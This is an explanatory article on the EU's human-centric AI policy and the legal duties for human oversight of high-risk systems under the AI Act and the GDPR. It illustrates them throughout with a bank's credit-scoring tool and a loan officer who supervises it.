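# Human-centric AI in the European Union, from supervising and checking AI decisions to earning trust

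## What human-centric AI means and where the idea comes from

Human-centric AI is the European Union's name for artificial intelligence that serves people, respects their rights and remains under their control. The phrase appears in the EU's AI strategy of 2018, in the guidelines and research calls that followed, and in the AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the Union. Much of the policy relies on human oversight, also known as supervision, in which an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system who can correct, override or stop it.

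Suppose a couple apply to a bank for €18,000 to replace their heating. The loan officer handling the file sees an AI system's recommendation, "refuse", with a score and two reasons: a short employment history and a high level of existing debt. The bank bought the system from a software company. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider because it developed the system and put it on the market, and the bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. The system is high-risk because it scores credit, and the Act attaches strict duties to such systems. The officer is the supervisor, the person the bank assigns to oversee the system or its outputs.

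The two reasons on the screen come from explainable AI (XAI), methods that show people why a model produced an output. The officer may read the reasons, find them sensible and click "accept". Or she may open the payslips, discover that one applicant has held the same job for six years, and conclude that the system used an old record. Only the second course is verification, which means checking whether a particular output is right against evidence that does not come from the AI.

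Trust is also different from reliance. Trust is a willingness to depend on the system, while reliance is the act of following its output, which can occur without trust. An officer under time pressure may follow recommendations she doubts, while a colleague who thinks highly of the system may overrule it on a file he knows well. A survey of how much staff trust the software would therefore be a poor measure of how they use it.

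The bank should want appropriate reliance, which means that officers follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Two tendencies can prevent this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. *The European commitment to human-centered technology*, by Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues, researchers in human-computer interaction at the University of Lübeck, describes much the same pair of failures as over-reliance (or complacency) and unwarranted mistrust. Counting overrides does not show whether officers are relying on the AI appropriately. If the system is wrong on 50 applications in 1,000 and the officers overrule it 50 times, they may have caught every error. They may equally have overruled 50 sound recommendations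 and missed all 50 errors, which leaves the bank with 100 wrong decisions instead of the 50 the machine would have made alone.

### From a strategy to a checklist

At first, the policy was about jobs and investment at least as much as supervision. The European Commission's strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (25 April 2018) put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, against €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It set three aims: raise Europe's technological capacity and its use of AI, prepare for social and economic change, and secure an appropriate ethical and legal framework. The word "human-centric" appears under the second aim, in a passage about retraining workers whose jobs AI may change or remove.

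The ideas later described as "human-centric" appear in the same strategy, under its third aim. There the European Commission argued that people need to understand how the technology works if they are to trust it, and called for research into explainability for that reason. It also asked for thought about when a system should tell users how to reach a human, and how to make sure that someone can check or correct a system's decisions. By December 2018, when the Commission issued a coordinated plan with the member states, the Union's stated ambition included promoting a human-centric approach around the world.

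The Commission appointed an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. According to Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group had to write ethics guidelines and policy and investment recommendations. The guidelines came first. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) went out for consultation on 18 December and drew more than 500 comments. The final version, which is not legally binding, followed on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements.

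On the same day, the Commission adopted *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Communication, or formal policy statement to the other EU institutions, that endorsed the seven requirements. The Communication gave "human-centric AI" the broad meaning it still has. It describes AI as a tool for increasing human well-being, not an end in itself, and holds that applications should enhance people's abilities rather than replace them. It also treats trust as a prerequisite for the whole approach. A year earlier, the word "human-centric" had appeared in connection with retraining workers, which was now one of several parts of the idea.

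In the Communication, the European Commission also made a commercial argument for ethical AI. It called ethical AI a "win-win proposition" because respect for rights would ease public acceptance and give European companies a recognisable brand. Anyone who funds or judges these systems should distinguish between trust that a system has to deserve and trust that helps to sell it. A bank could increase the second kind with a reassuring leaflet, without changing how it lends.

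The guidelines included a list of questions for checking a system against the requirements, and the Commission invited organisations to try it out from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The High-Level Expert Group on AI counted more than 350 stakeholders who took part. The group's revised version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), is a self-assessment and appeared on 17 July 2020. The group recommends that it be completed by a team that includes developers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system, so in the bank's case the loan officer would take part. It also advises assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights before starting on the list.

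Even the High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the requirements. The legal blog Inside Global Tech (2020) pointed out at the time that ALTAI was not mandatory and that companies had no certification scheme to show they had followed it.

### The seven requirements, and the two that concern supervision

The table gives the seven requirements with, for each, a question adapted from ALTAI to the bank's case.

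| Requirement | A question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Could the officers come to over-rely on the recommendation? |
| Technical robustness and safety | What happens when the system returns a result with low confidence? |
| Privacy and data governance | Has the bank assessed what the system does with applicants' personal data? |
| Transparency | Can the bank trace which data led to a given recommendation? |
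| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Has the bank tested for bias against particular groups of applicants? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Could the officers lose the skill of judging a loan themselves? |
| Accountability | Can outsiders audit the system, and can a wronged applicant obtain redress? |

The first requirement covers agency and oversight. Agency means that the system should help people make better-informed choices and should not limit or misguide them. Oversight protects that agency, and the guidelines list three arrangements for it, which the European Commission defines in a footnote to the Communication.

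Human-in-the-loop means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. At the bank, no application goes through until an officer has dealt with it. According to the footnote, this is neither possible nor desirable in many cases. When a filter screens card payments in milliseconds, for example, an officer has no time to intervene.

Human-on-the-loop means that humans can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it once it runs. The bank's analysts might help set the refusal threshold, track the refusal rate each month, and step in when it drifts, but they would not look at each file.

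Human-in-command is the broadest of the three. It means being able to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it. The bank's management is in command if, for example, it can decide not to use the system for mortgages, or can set how much discretion officers have and ensure they can override a recommendation.

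Organisations can tick as many of the three as apply in ALTAI, but the labels only describe what a supervisor is able to do. An officer who approves each file is in the loop even if she has ninety seconds per file and has never disagreed with the system. In its oversight questions, the High-Level Expert Group on AI also asks whether supervisors have had specific training in oversight, whether there is a "stop button" or a safe way to abort, and whether the organisation can detect and respond to adverse effects, but not how often supervisors catch wrong outputs.

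How much oversight an AI system needs depends on the stakes. The European Commission compares an application that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and accepts lighter supervision for the first. It also says that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more the organisation has to test it and the more strictly it has to govern it. A bank that lets software decide small loans on its own therefore needs more testing beforehand and tighter control afterwards than a bank whose officers examine every file.

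The rule is sensible, but it gives no quantities, and organisations will be tempted to conclude that more oversight justifies less testing. A bank could then assign a hurried officer to review the system's decisions and use her presence to justify light testing. The wording gives some protection against this because it refers to the oversight a human "can exercise". An officer without the time, information or authority to disagree can exercise very little, even if oversight is officially her job.

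Transparency, the other requirement that matters most for supervision, has three elements in ALTAI. Traceability means recording which data and which model or rules led to a recommendation. Explainability means explaining both the technical process and the reasoning behind a particular output in terms a non-expert can follow. Communication means telling users what the system is for, how accurate it is and where it fails. The European Commission also wants organisations to explain how far the system shapes their decisions and why they deployed it. For the couple with the broken heating, an explanation of the system's influence may matter as much as any list of factors, because it would tell them whether the officer really made the decision.

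The High-Level Expert Group on AI acknowledges that explainability has limits. Some models are black boxes, which means nobody can say why a given input produced a given output. For these models, the group calls for other measures, such as traceability, auditability and openness about what the system can and cannot do, provided the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

### The chain of assumptions

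Together, these documents imply a three-step argument: explanations let users check decisions, checking makes supervision effective, and effective supervision justifies trust. No single text sets out the argument in this form, and some go directly from explanation to trust. The 2018 strategy moves straight from understanding the technology to trusting it, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI calls explainability crucial for building and maintaining users' trust. But checking and supervision matter most, because an explanation that raises trust without helping anyone catch an error only makes the officer more confident in whatever the machine recommends.

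Each link is an empirical claim, or contains one, and a researcher can test it without settling the others.

One could test the first by giving two groups of loan officers the same files, some with deliberately wrong recommendations, showing explanations to only one group, and counting the errors each group catches. Calero Valdez and colleagues argue that people can oversee a system only to the extent that they perceive, understand and predict how it processes information, which suggests that explanations would help. But they also warn that large amounts of information may persuade users to judge an outcome favourably without verifying it. Whether an explanation helps or hinders checking probably depends on its form, the task and the time available. Officers can also check a recommendation without any explanation, for example by going straight to the payslips.

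The second link can break even when the first one holds. The officer finds the outdated employment record, but the bank does not let her overrule a score below a certain level, or it requires twenty minutes of paperwork and a conversation with her manager for each override. The couple still do not get their loan, even though she checked. A test of this link compares what supervisors noticed with what the organisation finally decided.

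The third link combines two questions. Surveys can show whether people trust a supervised system, but whether they should trust it depends on how well the system and its supervisors perform together. The answers can differ because an applicant can rarely tell whether a supervisor checked a decision properly or just signed it. In a note on accuracy, the High-Level Expert Group on AI observes that users' confidence depends on how closely their expectations match the system's actual performance, and so urges organisations to communicate accuracy figures. On this view, the aim is for trust to match performance, which means people should trust a poor system less.

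Independent audits, thorough testing and a working appeals procedure can also each justify trust in a system, even if the officer doesn't understand any of its recommendations. The Communication assumes this when it calls for more testing and stricter governance where humans can exercise less oversight.

### Explainable AI and human-centred design

Human-centric AI is a wider aim than explainable AI (XAI), although people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. XAI is a technical means to that aim. In the EU's scheme, explainability is only one of three elements of transparency, which is itself one of seven requirements. Human-centric AI also covers authority, rights, safety and redress.

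In the loan case, the wider aim adds protections that an explanation alone can't provide. A perfect explanation might tell the officer that existing debt accounted for most of the refusal, but it would not give her the authority to grant the loan anyway, keep the system running safely when its data feed fails, or give the couple someone to appeal to. Some of these protections come from law that is older than the AI guidelines. According to the European Commission's summary of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, people facing a decision based solely on automated processing can obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the outcome. ALTAI adds "redress by design", which means building in procedures from the start to detect and rectify wrong decisions, including those of a system that is working perfectly. For example, a model can perform exactly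 as its makers intended and still refuse someone who would have repaid the loan in full.

A second related term is "human-centred AI", which comes from design research. Its best-known advocate is the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who set out the approach in a 2020 article and a 2022 book. Shneiderman treats human control and automation as two separate dimensions and argues that a good design can score high on both, whereas designers had long tended to see them as opposite ends of a single scale. A modern camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer keeps control of the picture. A designer who follows this approach would ask whether the loan officer can correct the employment date on her screen and see the recommendation change.

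The EU phrase describes a policy aim for governments, companies and regulators, and it comes with rights and, since the AI Act, with penalties. The design term describes an approach for people who build products. Work by Calero Valdez and colleagues suggests that each needs the other. They argue that the Act's requirements on oversight, safety and transparency depend on how people perceive and interpret AI, so nobody can meet them without research on human-computer interaction. In practice the terms get mixed. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* (Estévez Almenzar, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2022) to clarify such terms, but its recommended citation has "human-centred" in the title.

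### Is the term too vague to test?

That small slip is part of a broader complaint, supported by good evidence, that "human-centric" is too vague to check. Estévez Almenzar and colleagues collected 230 terms because research and policy documents do not always use the same vocabulary, which leads to misunderstandings. DataEthics.eu, an organisation sympathetic to the EU approach, describes it as having several interconnected meanings, including a legal framework and a condition for human responsibility. The Commission's own usage also varies. Sometimes "human-centric" describes the whole programme, and in 2019 the Commission called trust a prerequisite of human-centric AI. But its *AI Excellence* page, which was still carrying news in April 2026, lists "human-centric" as just one desirable quality alongside "sustainable", "secure", "inclusive" and "trustworthy". With such varied usage, the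 term can't be used to settle a dispute about whether the bank's software complies.

The usual reply to the objection that "human-centric" is too vague to test is that the requirements and the law make it specific. Whether a loan system is human-centric has no clear answer, but it is possible to check whether the loan officer can override it, whether she has had training, and whether the bank can trace the data behind a refusal. Recital 27 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes the seven principles as non-binding and mentions them alongside the Act's legally binding requirements, so a provider or deployer can find its duties in the articles without having to interpret the term.

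This reply is right about where to look, but part of the problem recurs there. Calero Valdez and colleagues, writing while the Act was in the last stages of the legislative process, objected that many of its terms lacked detail. For example, the duty to provide information about a high-risk system's accuracy and limitations did not specify how detailed that information must be or which methods a developer could use. ALTAI has a similar gap. One of its questions is whether an organisation has procedures to prevent over-reliance, and a bank can truthfully answer yes if all it has is one training slide. That answer doesn't show whether officers catch bad recommendations. To find that out, someone has to give them files with known errors and count how many they catch.

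## Working out what EU law requires

The bank's duties under the AI Act depend on how the system is used and on the bank's role. The bank has to ask whether the system is high-risk, whether it is the system's provider or deployer, which duties follow, and when they begin. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed most of the duties on supervision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a separate law that already applies to the couple's loan application, whatever the bank concludes about the AI Act.

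### Is the system high-risk?

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product that one of these laws covers, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second way is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential services.

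Annex III lists credit scoring. The entry, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's draft examples include a system that turns a person's income and payment behaviour into a number to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, which is almost exactly what the bank's tool does.

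The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by the purpose its provider intends for it. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, so the class stays the same even if a loan officer makes the decision. If the provider splits the software into several modules that together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission would assess them as one system.

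A provider can claim the exemption in Article 6(3) for a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares an assessment that someone else will make. But the exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of someone's data to evaluate personal aspects such as their economic situation. Credit scoring does this, so the software company cannot use the exemption.

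For other systems, human involvement can affect whether a borderline case counts as high-risk. In the Commission's examples on public benefits, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk because its answers influence her decision. A tool that summarises medical reports for her can qualify for the exemption if she must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If case handlers stop opening the reports, the reason for the exemption no longer applies, but the provider's paperwork will look the same.

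Much of the other software used in lending also falls outside the credit-scoring entry. The European Commission would leave out marketing segmentation, tools that value collateral, tools that monitor existing borrowers solely for the bank's internal prudential purposes, and systems that assess only companies. It would also leave out assistants that help applicants fill in the form, even if they tell applicants how an answer may affect their chances. The draft is hard to follow on sole traders. It counts them as natural persons even in their commercial activity, but one of its examples says that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated small business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A bank that lends to sole traders would be wise to treat its scoring tool as high-risk until someone settles the point.

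The European Commission published these drafts on 19 May 2026. Consultation ran until 23 July, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, and the Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

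### Who is the provider, and who is the deployer?

In the loan case the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but one organisation can be both. A company that has a system developed for it also counts as a provider if it puts the system on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* quotes the Act's definition of a deployer, which covers anyone who uses a system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The bank would be both provider and deployer if it had commissioned the tool and put it into service under its own name.

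A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Article 25 makes it one if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, if the bank instructs a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applications, the bank becomes the provider of a credit-scoring system. It must then meet all of a provider's obligations, including technical documentation for a model it did not build.

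The 2026 amendments specify that the original supplier must in this situation provide documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The supplier doesn't have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service may be enough, so the bank should read them before it starts the project.

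Many lenders buy credit scores from an agency that runs the scoring system. In the Commission's draft examples, the agency is the deployer, and its system is high-risk even though another firm uses the score to decide on the loan. On that reading, the supervisor the Act requires works at the agency, although the person who could check the applicant's payslips works at the bank.

### What the provider must build: Article 14

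Article 14, on human oversight, is mostly about design. Paragraph 1, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider can easily foresee that an officer might click "accept" without opening the file, so it has to account for that. The paragraph refers in particular to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy or data quality. A provider cannot offer oversight as a replacement for those requirements.

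Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the product, where that is technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the software company might show the date of each employment record on screen and tell the bank to have a second officer look at any refusal close to the threshold.

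Paragraph 4 has five parts, each describing something the supervisor must be able to do.

| Clause | What the supervisor must be able to do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | The officer knows that scores are less reliable for people who have recently moved to the country, and notices when refusals jump |
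| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to go along with a recommendation like "refuse" |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly, using the tools available | She can see that "short employment history" lowered the score, and which record it came from |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can grant the loan despite the score |
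| 4(e) | Intervene in the system, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Someone can switch off the scoring, and applications then go to officers instead of ending in automatic refusal |

The provider must do all of this "as appropriate and proportionate", so a software company could reasonably give the stop function to the bank's operations team and leave it off each officer's screen.

Clause 4(b) requires the provider to enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives recommendations to people who decide, as the bank's does. It does not require anyone to show that over-reliance has gone down, so a notice at the top of the screen might be enough to satisfy the clause taken alone. Paragraph 1 is a better basis for asking more because it requires effective oversight, and oversight that regularly fails through over-reliance is hard to call effective.

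Clause 4(d) obliges only the software company, which must supply a system that officers can override. Whether the bank must let them override it depends on Article 26.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 requires a person to check an individual output before anyone uses it. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception may remove the rule where people need it most.

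### What the provider must tell the bank: Article 13

A supervisor can understand the system's limitations only if the bank knows them. Article 13, as published on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use.

The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics behind it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy or create risks to people's rights. They must also describe the oversight measures from Article 14. The provider has to give performance figures for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", and describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

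So the Act does not require an explanation for every output. A provider could offer a model with no explanation feature and argue that the instructions, accuracy figures and training let officers interpret the score well enough. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept this for credit. Calero Valdez and colleagues objected that the duty does not specify how detailed the information must be, and this is still true of the final text. The bank can deal with some of this by contract. Before buying, it can ask for error rates near the refusal threshold and for results by age group and type of employment.

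Article 13 is about information for deployers. Nothing in it gives the couple a right to see the instructions.

### What the bank must do: Articles 26 and 4

Article 26 contains the deployer's duties. The central one for supervision is in paragraph 2, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which requires the bank to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

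Each of these words can be checked against facts at the bank. An officer who has never seen the accuracy figures lacks training. If she is not allowed to grant a loan below a certain score, she lacks authority, even if the software has an override button. "Support" is the vaguest of the four, but it ought to include time. The bank is free to organise its own resources, so it can choose how many supervisors to appoint and where they sit, provided they can carry out the measures the software company has indicated.

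The bank's other duties under Article 26 are more routine:

- It must use the system according to the instructions and, so far as it controls the input data, make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. The couple's outdated employment record may fall under this duty, and it more clearly offends the GDPR's rule that personal data be accurate.
- It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use.
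- It must keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months in most cases.
- It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them.

Two of these duties work differently for banks. A bank fulfils the general monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law, and it keeps the logs with the records that law already requires. This avoids duplication, but the governance rules were not written to detect whether loan officers defer to software, so a bank could comply with them without knowing whether its officers do.

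Article 27 also applies to credit scoring. The deployer, here the bank, must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use, and the assessment must describe how the bank will carry out human oversight. Since the 2026 amendments, the bank can reuse or cross-refer to the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, a similar assessment under the GDPR.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader and much less demanding. It applies to providers and deployers of every AI system, high-risk or not. The original version required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In the amended version, the European Union asks them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stated reason for the change is the burden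 on smaller companies.

The amendment does not change Article 26. A bank can no longer breach Article 4 just because one branch employee does not understand chatbots, but once Article 26 applies, the officer who supervises credit decisions will still need the necessary competence and training. Until then, only the weaker duty in Article 4 is in force.

### When a score counts as a decision: GDPR Article 22

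Under Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a general prohibition, so applicants don't have to invoke it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the organisation must still offer safeguards such as human intervention.

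Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. For years, credit agencies could argue that it did not cover them because they only calculated a score, and lenders could argue the same because an employee made the decision. The Court of Justice rejected the agencies' argument on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

SCHUFA is Germany's main credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it what data it held on her and how it had scored her. It told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan to someone with a low score. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into,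 carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 by taking no decision and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The SCHUFA ruling does not settle the couple's case, because their bank runs the tool itself. Their case depends on whether the officer has a meaningful role in the decision. EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines on automated decisions that human involvement has to be meaningful and should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 22 does not apply if the officer reads the payslips and can grant the loan, but it probably does if the officer confirms every "refuse" in ten seconds. The Court's concern about gaps in legal protection supports this reading, though the Court has yet to rule on a lender that scores applicants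 in-house and involves an employee in the decision.

This gives the bank a reason to care about real supervision well before the AI Act's duties begin. If its officers merely pass on the machine's result, the bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR for every loan it refuses.

### What explanation the couple can get

When Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, under Article 15. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what that means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough.

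The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An explanation of this kind would have let the couple spot the error. It might have told them that the system had recorded eight months in the current job, and that it would have recommended granting the loan if it had recorded six years.

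A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right that applies even if the decision was not solely automated. It covers a decision that a deployer bases on output from an Annex III system (critical infrastructure excepted), if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The couple would still have this right if an officer was really involved in the decision, and they would also learn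 how far the system had influenced her.

The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right's practical impact may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations under Article 86 that enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. The article's wording does not go quite that far. An account of the "main elements" might mention employment history without giving the eight months, and the couple would then have nothing to correct.

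For a consumer loan, the EU's more specific 2023 Consumer Credit Directive may matter more than either. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. Under the directive, a consumer whose creditworthiness check involves automated processing can ask the lender for an explanation, give their view and request a review. These rights do not require a solely automated decision either, and where they apply, Article 86 probably adds little.

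The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU restated in the same regulation that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from specific rules on using sensitive data to detect bias and on regulatory test environments. In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 to let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. Because that proposal is going through its own legislative process, the bank should check the consolidated text of the GDPR before relying on the present wording.

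### When the duties begin

Sources differ on when the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

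| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 4 on AI literacy, in its original version |
| 27 July 2026 | The lighter version of Article 4 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, which on its face covers Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13, 14 and 26 for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
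| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

It is unclear whether Article 86 has any practical effect before December 2027. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the start date as 2 August 2026, and the amendments postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which do not include Article 86. But one of the postponed sections contains the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk, so a bank could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to apply to until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the legislators left Article 86's date unchanged when they moved the others. The bank's easiest option is to answer requests now, since it may owe an explanation under another law anyway.

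By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt acts specifying where the law on regulated products already protects people as well as the AI Act does. Those acts may limit particular AI Act requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, for makers of these products. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, with equivalent AI rules due by 2 August 2028.

The exemption for older systems may matter more to the bank than any date in the table. If a system is on the market before the duties begin, they apply only once its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. A bank could therefore buy an unchanged 2026 scoring tool in 2029 and have no duty under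 Article 26 to appoint competent supervisors for it.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Lenders regularly retrain credit models as the economy shifts. If retraining counts, most tools will soon lose the exemption. Otherwise, some may keep it for many years. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 in any case.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Omnibus is more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments did not change this. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could also call the amendments cosmetic on supervision, since they left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

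### Who decides whether oversight is effective?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but it gives no way to tell whether they can. Supervisors must "properly" understand the system and "duly" monitor it. The article sets no share of errors they must catch, no minimum time per case and no test they must pass.

The software company has to state in its instructions how accurate the model is and by what metrics, but for human oversight it only has to describe the measures. It could report that the model is wrong on 5% of files without ever finding out whether loan officers correct any of those errors, even though the decision the applicant gets depends on both the model and the loan officer.

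Some criticism of Article 14 is out of date. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, withdrew its earlier complaint, based on the 2021 proposal, that the article provides little detail on supervisors' responsibilities. In the adopted Act, Article 14 lists the five abilities supervisors need, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties on competence, training, authority and support. These provisions still leave open how to show that supervisors who have all of this catch errors.

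Defenders of the Act can reasonably reply that no single test could fit every use. A loan officer can take a day to compare a score with payslips, while someone watching a live camera feed has seconds and perhaps a poor photograph. A catch rate that would be excellent in one setting could be alarming in the other, so the law sets the aim and leaves the test to technical standards and the context of use. Defenders can also point to Article 9, which requires the provider to test a high-risk system against metrics it has defined in advance. Oversight is one of the measures meant to reduce the risk, so it arguably belongs in that test, although the provider still chooses the metrics.

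For now, the main weakness of the reply is that the standards are late. European standards bodies were supposed to turn the Act's requirements into harmonised standards. Once a standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The rest were still in development, including the draft on human oversight, logging and transparency (prEN 18229-1).

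The Commission has also yet to issue the guidelines that the amended Article 96 requires on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Those articles cover both the design of oversight and the appointment of supervisors. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. The guideline refers to the Act as it stood in June 2024, but it remains usable because Article 14 has not changed.

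A finished standard may still have the same gap as ALTAI if it requires only a documented procedure, a training plan and an override button. A standard that made providers or deployers report how many known errors their supervisors catch would come much closer to the ordinary meaning of "effectively". Nothing in Article 14 or Article 26 prevents the bank from testing its supervisors this way now, and a record of the results would be better evidence of effective oversight than a description of the screen.

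## What EU research programmes fund and what their projects show

The AI Act does not specify how to show that a person supervising an AI system catches its errors. The EU funds research on systems that people can supervise, which could lead to better tests of this. The money comes mainly from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021–2027, and before that from Horizon 2020.

The European Commission first publishes a work programme that describes each topic it wants to fund and sets a budget. Universities, companies and public bodies form consortia and bid. Outside experts score the bids, and the winners sign a grant agreement that fixes what they must deliver. They report on their own work at intervals, and the Commission publishes summaries on CORDIS, its database of research projects. A summary that calls the results "promising" may therefore reflect the project team's own view.

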